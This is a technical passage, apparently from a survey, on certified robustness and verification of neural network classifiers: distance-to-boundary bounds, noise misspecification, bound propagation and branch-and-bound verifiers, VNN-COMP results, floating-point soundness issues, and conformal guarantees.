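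Classifiers can make mistakes on inputs that are not close to the true decision boundary. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes classifiers that judged whether a drawn curve crosses itself, a task with an exact right answer. About 53% of the misclassified drawings were very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of drawings in general. For the other 47%, the learned boundary was some distance from the true one.

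### Two Gaussian classes, where distance does predict the label

In one special case, distance determines how likely the label is to be correct. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and each class's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around the class mean, with the same standard deviation s for both classes and in every direction. Let D be the distance between the means, and let t be an input's signed distance from the plane halfway between them, positive on A's side.

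1. The density of class A at x is proportional to exp(−‖x − a‖²/(2s²)), where a is its mean. The density of class B has the same form with mean b.
2. If we measure positions from the midpoint, everything in ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² cancels except 2Dt.
3. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is therefore Dt/s².
4. Because the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−Dt/s²)).

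This is the logistic function. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) proves that a network reproduces these probabilities if it is flexible enough and minimises the usual training loss over the whole population rather than a sample. With D = 4 and s = 1, the label A is right 88% of the time at a distance of 0.5, 98.2% at a distance of 1 and 99.97% at A's mean. The 1.8% error at a distance of 1 comes from overlap between the classes, so greater stability under noise would not remove it.

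The formula is sensitive to how common the classes are. If A makes up 1% of inputs but the network keeps the halfway boundary, the label A at a distance of 1 is right only 36% of the time. This could happen when a network trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans is used in a screening programme.

The equal-spread formula also fails far from the data if the spreads differ. For example, if classes A and B have means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the true boundary near the middle moves only from 0 to 0.25, but a second boundary appears at 10.15, because the wider distribution has the higher density far out in both directions. At 12, the formula puts the chance of B at about 10⁻²¹, while the correct value is 99.8%. No realistic training set would reveal the second boundary, since practically no inputs from either class land beyond it. It matters only once the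 system receives inputs unlike its training data.

Neural networks have this problem even without Gaussian classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100% along almost every straight line out from the origin. Far enough out, the network is a single linear function, so one class's lead grows without limit. The certified distance is that lead divided by a fixed Lipschitz constant, so it grows without limit too. In the earlier two-class example, the point (1, 3) is 2 from the boundary and (1000, 1000) is 1,399 from it, even if no training input was near (1000, 1000).

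The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a limited range. For unbounded inputs, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score dominates far from the training data. If the system treats that class as "refer to a person", a distant input no longer gets a familiar label with a very large certificate.

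### Certificates around inputs with known labels

Another repair is to start from training inputs, whose labels we know. If the network labels a training input correctly, and the true class does not change within the certified radius, every input within that radius gets the right label. The guarantee would be useful if new inputs landed in such regions.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, ICML 2023) reports that certified regions around training images rarely contain test images. One example is a handwritten "1" from the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Its nearest training image was 0.53 away in the ℓ∞ norm, but the network labelled an altered image only 0.2 from that training image as "8", so no valid certificate around the training image could reach the test image. The paper reports that neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of the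 test images. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and even the two most similar images of any digit were farther apart than that.

Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by the network's own units. For each digit, their pattern lists the units that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. A verifier proved that the network labels every input following the pattern for the digit 1 as "1", and 84% of the test images of 1 follow it. This greatly improves coverage, but the proof still concerns only what the network outputs. Across the ten digits, 24 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their official label. They argue that such images look ambiguous to people as well.

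A guarantee of correctness needs some assumption about the true boundary. Balcan and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known family, and they consider every boundary in that family that fits the training data. Where all of these boundaries give the same label, that label must be right. They define the reliability radius as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the boundaries disagree or give a label different from the input's.

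Suppose the true rule is a threshold on a single number, the training inputs up to 2 belong to B, and those from 3 upwards belong to A. A network might put its threshold at 2.5, so an input at 3.4 is 0.9 from the learned boundary. But the true threshold could be anywhere between 2 and 3, so the reliability radius is only 0.4, the distance from 3.4 to 3. With σ = 0.1, the probability of a wrong answer is at most Φ(−4), or about 1 in 32,000. Using the distance to the learned boundary would have given Φ(−9), or about 10⁻¹⁹.

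This is the best repair in principle, because the resulting distance concerns the truth. Its weakness is the choice of family. Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit the same training data while giving almost any answer elsewhere, which leaves little or no region where they all agree. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) makes a related distinction for linear rules. The distance certifies the rule with its fitted coefficients, but a claim about the population rule must also account for uncertainty in those coefficients.

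*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) instead assumes a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the true function can change. From this constant, the paper derives a bound on the network's error that grows with distance from the nearest training input. The bound is like a Lipschitz certificate, except that the constant describes the true function rather than the network, so it can't be calculated from the weights. An earlier version of the method divided the constant between layers by rules of thumb, and the true error exceeded its supposedly worst-case bounds in up to 8.2% of cases. The new version removed those violations.

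### When the norm measures the wrong changes

A large certified radius can itself cause errors if the true class changes inside it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4. They altered 100 test images within that limit so that people would read a different digit.

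An automated method changed people's answer for 37% of the images, and editing by hand changed it for 88%. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated set and 12% of the handmade one. Its certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that its output would stay the same, which made it wrong on images where people's answer had changed.

The norm can also overstate a change. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture contains a full-height vertical edge between black and white, and the camera moves, shifting the edge sideways by one pixel. This changes 32 × 3 = 96 values by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of 9.8. Almost nobody would notice the shift, but it is nearly twenty times a boundary distance of 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

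Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A practical alternative is to limit the claim to specific kinds of change. For sensor noise or rounding, engineers can measure the size of the changes and check that they don't alter the true class. Camera movements need their own description, such as a range of angles and offsets.

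### When the noise is different from the assumed noise

Return to r = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, where the crossing probability is Φ(−5). If the noise has a mean shift b towards the boundary and a true standard deviation τ, the probability becomes Φ(−(r − b)/τ). Small errors in the assumptions then have large effects:

| Actual noise in the direction of the boundary | Probability of crossing |
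|---|---|
| As assumed | about 3 in 10 million |
| Mean shifted by 0.2 | about 1 in 740 |
| Standard deviation of 0.15 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| Both of these | about 1 in 44 |
| Assumed mean and standard deviation, but Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | about 1 in 1,500 |

Student's t distribution looks much like a bell curve near the centre but has heavier tails. An engineer who checked only the mean and standard deviation of the noise would miss the difference, and the true failure probability would be about 2,300 times the calculated one.

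The crossing probability also depends on the direction in which the boundary lies, as the earlier example of uneven noise showed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.3 in another, the crossing probability at r = 0.5 ranges from 3 in 10 million to 4.8%, depending on that direction. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) found on two small datasets that ranking inputs by distance gave a different order from ranking them by their actual chance of changing label.

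They propose to fix this by modelling the noise separately for each application and estimating the failure probability by sampling. They think this is bound to fail when inputs have many features, which seems too pessimistic because the accuracy of a sampled proportion depends on the sample size and the proportion itself, not on the number of features. The harder problems are describing the noise correctly in thousands of dimensions and drawing the very large samples that rare failures require.

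A general correction uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If P is the assumed distribution and Q the real one, then for every failure set

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

The inequality follows from the definition, but the correction is usually too large to be useful. For two Gaussians with the same spread and means b apart, the formula in Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, reduces to 2Φ(b/(2σ)) − 1. A shift of 0.2 gives a correction of 68%, while the true probability of failure at our flat boundary is 1 in 740. The correction is this large because it has to cover the event whose probability the shift changes most, and that event is far more common than a failure at five standard deviations. Keeping the correction below one in a million would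 require knowing the mean to within about 2.5 millionths of σ.

An error in the spread is even worse in high dimensions. If σ is off by 1% in each of 3,072 dimensions, the lengths of the noise vectors change enough to make the total variation distance about 30%. At the flat boundary, the same error raises the failure probability only from 2.9 to 3.7 in 10 million.

Knowing what kind of error to expect gives much tighter bounds. For a mean shift of at most b in any direction, the formula from randomized smoothing limits the new failure probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + b/σ), where p is the old one. With b = 0.2 this again gives 1 in 740, but for a failure set of any shape. If we know only the mean and standard deviation in the direction of a flat boundary, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8%. This bound holds for every distribution with those values, but it is a weak guarantee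 for a rare failure.

The population of inputs can also shift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. This breaks exchangeability, which conformal methods rely on: the assumption that reordering old and new cases would not change their joint distribution. Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses it to bound the worst average loss over all populations within a chosen distance of the original. The method treats the network as a black box and gives informative bounds even for a large ImageNet classifier.

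For rare failures, Hellinger distance can give a tighter bound than total variation, but the bound still doesn't guarantee that failures stay rare. If the original failure rate is 3 in 10 million and the new population is within a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the new rate is at most 2.0%. Converting that distance to total variation first gives a limit of 14%. Both limits require a justification for the 0.1, which data from the old scanner cannot provide.

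### When somebody chooses the input

Because r is the distance to the boundary, some change of length r reaches it. An attacker who can make that change and knows its direction will succeed every time, even if random noise would cross the boundary only 3 times in 10 million. The probability is calculated for random noise, so it does not measure the risk from this attacker.

An attacker who can only change the input by less than the certified distance r still cannot change the output, whatever the boundary's shape or the attacker's strategy. For security, reporting this distance is therefore better than reporting the probability derived from it, although the probability looks much more impressive.

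If an attacker moves the input a distance a towards a flat boundary and random noise then acts on it, the probability of crossing is Φ(−(r − a)/σ), just as with a mean shift. For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a move of 0.4 gives a probability of 16%, and a move of 0.5 gives 50%.

An attacker with a copy of the network may not need to design a perturbation, because they can keep trying random noise until the output changes, then submit only the successful version. At a failure probability of 3 in 10 million, this takes about 3.5 million attempts on average, which requires little compute for a small network. The attacker can also search for an original input that is already mislabelled or close to the boundary, so a low average failure rate over the population offers little protection.

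The defender usually sees only the altered input, so its distance from the boundary is easy to misread. In the earlier two-class example, an attacker could move (1, 3) by 5 units straight across the boundary to (−2, −1). The network would then answer B, and the new input would be 3 units from the boundary, farther than the original was. That distance proves that the original input also got the answer B if the attacker moved it by less than 3 units, but here the attacker moved it by 5.

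Sometimes a network needs to be robust only to changes that would flip its decision in one direction. Balcan and colleagues consider loan applications, where an applicant who already qualifies has no reason to falsify anything. The relevant distance is then from each application that should be refused to the nearest one the network would approve, counting only changes the applicant could make.

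## What formal verification proves, and sound bounds on probability

A formal verifier tries to prove that a network meets a specification on every input in a region. The proof makes no assumption about the noise or who chooses the input. Researchers have since adapted the same techniques to bound failure probabilities without first finding a distance.

### Bound propagation

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so no verifier can try them all. Bound propagation instead works through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on what each unit can output anywhere in the region. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how:

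- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- m = h₁ − h₂ + 3

Here m is the permitted class's score minus the only other class's score, and it equals 3 at the input (0, 0). We want to know whether m stays positive when each coordinate can change by up to ε.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Both 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ lie between −3ε and 3ε, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 3ε. The lead m is therefore at least 0 − 3ε + 3, which is positive if ε is below 1.

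This is pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. The unit h₂ reaches 3ε only at (ε, −ε), where h₁ equals ε rather than 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie below or above it:

1. ReLU(z) is at least z/2 for every z, so h₁ ≥ ½(2x₁ + x₂).
2. Over the range from −3ε to 3ε, ReLU(z) is at most ½(z + 3ε), so h₂ ≤ ½(2x₁ − x₂ + 3ε).
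3. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x₁ and gives m ≥ x₂ − 1.5ε + 3.

The smallest possible x₂ is −ε, so m is at least 3 − 2.5ε. This proves the specification for any ε below 1.2. CROWN, a widely used method, applies the same idea to networks with many layers. A later version adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible.

### Branch-and-bound

If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, it can split on the sign of 2x₁ − x₂.

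If 2x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the lead m is at least 3. Otherwise, h₂ equals 2x₁ − x₂. Since h₁ is at least 2x₁ + x₂, m is at least 2x₂ + 3, and so at least 3 − 2ε. Both cases are safe for any ε below 1.5.

The three methods certify ℓ∞ distances of 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The last is the true distance, and no method can certify more because the two classes tie at (0.75, −1.5). Any radius that a verifier proves is a certified distance, so it can be used in a distance bound.

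Each split of this kind fixes one ReLU as active or inactive. Once every ReLU is fixed, the bounds are exact, so the method is complete (it eventually decides every case). But the number of branches can double with each split. Other verifiers split the region of inputs instead, which works well when there are only a few inputs.

### Using a verified box in a probability bound

Most verification problems use boxes, which limit the change to each coordinate separately. If a verifier has proved a box of half-width ε, independent Gaussian noise can cause a failure only by pushing at least one of the d coordinates out of it. So

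P(failure) ≤ 2d × Φ(−ε/σ).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a proved half-width of 2/255, this keeps the failure probability below one in a million if σ is at most 0.32 of a brightness level. Applying the ball bound to the ℓ2 ball of radius 2/255 inside the box would allow only about a ninth as much noise, so it's better to use the box directly. Even 0.32 of a brightness level is less than the rounding in an ordinary image file.

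### What verifiers can currently handle

The 2026 verification competition is the best recent evidence on how well verification scales. Its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks for the previous year. Ladner and colleagues found that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics processor.

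The overall rate hides large differences:

| Networks | Numbers in the input | Parameters in the largest network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

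The sentence classifiers are tiny but make up almost a third of all the problems, and without them the rate falls to 91%. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel. The people who propose the benchmarks choose the problems, and for CIFAR-100 they left out images that basic CROWN could already verify. These rates therefore do not measure what share of ordinary inputs a verifier can certify.

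Problems drawn from the six classifiers trained to make proofs possible were among the hardest. The organisers picked 60 such problems, deliberately including some that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

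A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong within its mathematical model, but a bug can make a sound method produce a false proof. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. That result warrants caution because the benchmark contains few problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof might go undetected. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

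### PROVEN: a flat boundary that has been proved

The linear bounds inside a verifier can also give a probability. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed how to do this with almost no extra computation. For one rival class:

1. Bound propagation finds a linear function A·x + b that is never larger than the lead m anywhere in the region.
2. Wherever this function is positive, m is positive too, so a failure inside the region requires A·x + b ≤ 0.
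3. Let μ be the function's value at the undisturbed input. If μ is positive, the plane on which the function is zero lies at a distance of μ/‖A‖₂.
4. Gaussian noise crosses that plane with the half-space probability, Φ(−μ/(σ‖A‖₂)).

Every failure in the region provably lies on or beyond this plane, so we don't need to assume that the boundary is flat. The plane is usually closer than the real boundary, which makes the bound conservative. To cover all the noise, we must also add the probability that the noise falls outside the region.

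If the noise in each coordinate is independent, symmetric and at most ε in size, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the last step and gives a failure probability of at most exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖A‖₂²)). Such noise cannot leave the region, so the bound needs no extra term for that possibility.

Weng and colleagues used this second version to find how much larger ε could be if the network only had to comply with probability 99.99%. They call this figure a confidence level, but it is a compliance probability, since the method draws no sample. Each result is an average over ten images:

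| Network | Largest ε with no failures | Largest ε at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% |

With an older way of bounding the ReLUs, the gain on two CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%.

These gains are surprisingly small. The worst change in the box lowers a linear function by ε‖A‖₁, while random changes lower it by more than 4.3ε‖A‖₂ less than 0.01% of the time. If the weights on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had the same size, ε‖A‖₁ would be 6.5 times as large as 4.3ε‖A‖₂, so a gain of several hundred per cent seems possible.

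The linear function becomes a looser bound as the region grows. In the two-input example, its value at the centre is 3 − 1.5ε, so a larger ε reduces the lead before any noise is added. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network had the same problem. Lowering the required compliance probability from 99.99% to 5% increased ε only from 0.00209 to 0.00210, so ε was limited mainly by the looser bounds rather than by rare noise values.

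The calculation covers one rival class at a time, so with nine rivals the failure probabilities can add up to 0.09%. The Gaussian version has a more serious flaw. Weng and colleagues limit σ to a third of the box's half-width, reasoning that 99.7% of the noise then falls inside, but that figure applies to a single pixel. With 784 independent pixels, all of them stay inside only 12% of the time, so the linear bound is not guaranteed to hold for most noise samples. A half-width of 5.3σ would reduce the chance of leaving the box to below 0.01%, but the linear bounds would have to hold over a larger region.

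### Splitting the inputs

Branch-and-bound can tighten a probability bound just as it tightens a worst-case bound. The verifier divides the inputs into boxes and uses bound propagation to classify each box as complying if every input in it complies, failing if every input fails, or undecided if the bounds prove neither. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the failing boxes and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes. Splitting an undecided box usually lets the verifier classify part of it, which narrows the gap between the two limits.

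*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, a fast verifier of this kind. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu networks, PV averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Its bounds on probability hold with certainty rather than at a confidence level.

PV can also handle specifications that a boundary distance cannot express. For example, one specification requires a hiring network's approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of its rate for an advantaged group. No single applicant can violate this requirement, so there is no failure set to measure a distance to. PV bounds the probabilities that make up the two rates and combines the bounds.

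Where to cut the boxes makes a big difference. A box far from the decision boundary needs no further splitting, while one that crosses it may need a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find good cuts:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and sample points in it.
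2. If some points comply and others fail, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit set by the specification.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes that roughly follow the boundary.
4. Check each new box with CROWN, and repeat until the undecided boxes have a small enough total probability.

This was up to ten times as fast as basic branch-and-bound on benchmarks that included ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. The samples only guide the cuts. CROWN still has to prove every box safe or unsafe, so a misleading sample wastes time but cannot make the result false. Step 2 judges closeness to the boundary by the margin between the network's output scores, not by distance. That would be a mistake in a distance bound, but it's harmless here because it only affects the cuts.

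The search starts from a large bounded region that contains, for example, 99.999% of the Gaussian noise. It never checks the remaining one in 100,000, so the upper bound on the failure probability cannot fall below that share. Bounding the probability of rarer failures requires a larger starting region.

All methods that split the inputs struggle with images. Halving each of 3,072 coordinates just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

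### Splitting the hidden units

BaB-prob (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether hidden units are active, as in the earlier worked proof. For each branch, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the input belongs to that branch and complies. It adds up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over all branches, then splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds.

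In the two-input network, let the noise be Gaussian with σ = 0.5. The network never fails in the branch where 2x₁ − x₂ is negative. In the other branch, m is at least 2x₂ + 3, so a failure requires both x₂ ≤ −1.5 and 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The probability that both hold is 0.13%, which is a valid upper bound on the failure probability after one split. If we also split on the sign of 2x₁ + x₂, the network is linear in every branch, and adding the branches' failure probabilities gives the exact total of 0.012%.

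Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PV and their own version of PROVEN. Each method had 120 seconds to decide whether the compliance probability was at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems that each method settled, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Networks | Numbers in the input | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
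| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 17% | 17% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV is clearly better with five inputs, and BaB-prob is better with many. But the image problems were quite mild. For CIFAR-10, 99.7% of the noise fell within a ball of radius 0.01. If this is an ℓ2 ball and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise in each value is about a twentieth of one brightness level. Each test also considered only one randomly chosen rival class.

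A bigger problem with calling these results proofs is that they rely on estimated probabilities. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes that it can calculate each branch's probability. That means finding the probability that Gaussian noise satisfies many linear inequalities at once, which is slow in high dimensions, so in the experiments they estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. The results therefore hold only with some level of confidence, which was calculated to be above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of them.

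Even this confidence is approximate, because the formula requires the true variances and the experiments used estimates. The formula also covers only a single check, but when the program's confidence was too low, it kept running and checked again later.

If we accept a confidence statement, it's not obvious why we need BaB-prob, because we could just run the network on noisy inputs. If it complies on 97% of 12,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives more than 99.99% confidence that its compliance probability is above 95%. This needs no bound propagation and works for any network. BaB-prob would have an advantage if it calculated the branch probabilities exactly, especially for failures too rare to sample.

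### Sampling inside the bounds

PT-LiRPA, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli introduced in 2025, introduces uncertainty at an earlier stage. Bound propagation needs a range for every hidden unit, and the provable ranges are often much too wide. PT-LiRPA instead estimates the ranges from random inputs. These narrower ranges give tighter bounds on the output, which hold with high probability rather than certainty.

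The two-input network shows both the gain and the risk of replacing a proved range with a narrower one. With ε = 1.25, the proved range of 2x₁ − x₂ is from −3.75 to 3.75, and linear bound propagation gives m ≥ −0.125, which doesn't settle whether the specification holds. With a range from −3.4 to 3.4, the same calculation gives m ≥ 0.05, and the specification appears to hold.

That conclusion is correct, but the calculation does not prove it. About 1% of the box lies outside the narrower range, in two opposite corners, and 100 random inputs have a 37% chance of missing both. A different network could fail in those corners. This kind of method is useful if failures there would be rare enough to accept, but it does not protect against an attacker who looks for them.

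### The same task with a distance bound

For the two-input network with σ = 0.5, the ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) to E is √(0.75² + 1.5²), or about 1.68. We can now compare the methods on a single problem:

| Method | What it uses | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| One linear bound, no splits | A plane in front of E, within the best box | about 3% |
| Verified box | ℓ∞ distance of 1.5 | 0.54% |
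| Ball bound | ℓ2 distance of 1.68 | 0.36% |
| BaB-prob, one split | Part of the shape of E | 0.13% |
| Half-space bound | ℓ2 distance and a proof that E is convex | 0.04% |
| BaB-prob, two splits | The whole shape of E | 0.012% (exact) |

A single distance gives a fairly good bound here, better than the linear bound with no splits, but only because there are just two inputs. For images, the ball bound is nearly useless at realistic noise levels, while a plane that provably lies in front of E can still give a small failure probability. Splitting tightens the bound further because it accounts for the directions in which E is close and how much probability each part contains.

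Splitting methods such as BaB-prob need more computation than bounds based on distance. A network built with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a distance r in a single run. On an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, BaB-prob took 65 seconds on average and settled only 57% of the problems. The same r also gives a bound for any σ, whereas the splitting methods have to recalculate their probabilities when the noise changes.

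### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The rounding errors behind Murray's false Lipschitz certificates also affect verifiers based on bound propagation. These verifiers usually prove results for networks that compute with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision.

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the deployed network. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

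The order of operations matters because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. An adversary can hide such a sum in a network and make its behavior depend on the result, so that the network behaves well on the verifier's computer and badly on the customer's. A verifier can correctly prove that the exact answer is 1 while the deployed network still computes 0 on some machines.

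The competition has to deal with rounding when it checks counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted inputs that were very slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another found a "counterexample" that the rules accepted. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to be exactly inside the region, and they run the network with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the specification only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but that those results still depend on the software.

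A company could do the same by fixing the software, hardware and order of operations, then verifying that exact program. This is difficult on graphics processors, which may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Another fix is to allow for rounding error. If rounding can change the lead m by at most η, the verifier should prove that the exact value of m is greater than η, instead of greater than 0. In the two-input network, the exact lead is at least 3 − 2ε, so allowing for η = 0.0001 reduces the certified distance only from 1.5 to 1.49995. η has to cover every order of operations that the deployed system might use. For a network containing the sum above, η would be at least 1, and the verifier would certify a much smaller distance or none.

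The competition's organisers also want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Checking them would catch bugs like those behind the incorrect results in 2026, but it would catch rounding errors only if the proof describes the floating-point program itself.

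## Conformal and sampling guarantees that use distance as a score

Conformal prediction ranks a new case among past cases whose outcomes we know, and its guarantee comes from counting ranks. We can rank the cases by their distance to the decision boundary, even if our estimates of that distance are poor. The method doesn't need the noise model and knowledge of the boundary's shape that distance bounds require, or a network small enough for formal verification.

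### The rank argument

Suppose we have K calibration cases and a new case, all given numerical scores in the same way. We assume that the cases are exchangeable, which is always true of independent draws from a single population.

1. Put all K + 1 scores in order. If no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1, because nothing distinguishes the new case from the others.
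2. The new score exceeds the p-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is p + 1 or higher.
3. There are K + 1 − p such ranks, so this happens with probability (K + 1 − p)/(K + 1).

To keep that probability at or below δ, we set p to (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Ties can only lower the probability.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove the same result in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* by adding an infinite score to the calibration set. The extra score matters when the set is small. With ten cases and δ = 5%, p is 11, and the 11th smallest score is the infinite one, so no finite threshold works. A finite threshold at δ = 5% requires at least 19 cases.

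### Distance as the score

A case is non-compliant if the network's output on it breaks the specification, for example by giving a scan the wrong label. We collect 99 non-compliant cases and measure how far each one lies from the network's decision boundary. With δ = 5%, p is 95, so we accept the network's output on a new case only if the case's distance exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99. We send every other case to a person. This rule accepts a new non-compliant case at most 5% of the time.

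The argument does not depend on geometry, so the guarantee holds even if the distances are inaccurate. They could come from DeepFool, which overestimates them, or from CLEVER, which can err in either direction. They could even be random numbers, though the rule would then also reject about 95% of the compliant cases. An overestimated distance could make the stated probability false in the earlier bounds, but here a bad estimate only makes the rule less useful.

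Filtering by distance can reject many correct answers even when the distance estimates are reasonable. In Yan and Weng's ImageNet experiments, catching most mistakes this way meant rejecting about half of the correct answers.

We have to choose the scoring method before looking at the calibration cases. If we try ten distance estimates on the same 99 cases and keep the one with the most convenient threshold, the new case is no longer interchangeable with the old ones. Retraining the network on its 99 known failures causes the same problem, and this mistake is easy to make because developers normally fix known failures.

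### The chance that an accepted case is non-compliant

The 5% is the chance that the rule accepts a case, given that the case is non-compliant. Someone relying on an accepted output wants to know the chance that an accepted case is non-compliant, which also depends on how common non-compliant cases are and how often the rule accepts compliant ones.

Suppose 1% of cases are non-compliant and the rule accepts 80% of compliant cases. Out of every 100,000 cases, it accepts at most 50 of the 1,000 non-compliant ones and 79,200 of the 99,000 compliant ones. The chance that an accepted case is non-compliant is therefore at most 50/79,250, or about 0.06%. Other values give very different answers:

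| Non-compliant share of all cases | Compliant cases accepted | Non-compliant share of accepted cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the distance carries no information. The rule sends 95% of the work to a person, and the accepted outputs are no more reliable than before. The conformal guarantee holds in all four rows, so we can't use it to determine which row we are in. To do that, we need separate estimates of the first two columns, which have their own sampling errors.

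### One calibration set and one input

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets we might have drawn. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. In practice we draw one set and use its threshold for months, and that threshold may be too low.

If the cases are independent draws and ties are impossible, we know exactly how much the acceptance rate varies between calibration sets. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) give the general formula in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 5%, the share of new non-compliant cases that the rule wrongly accepts follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. That share exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets and exceeds 9% for about one set in twenty.

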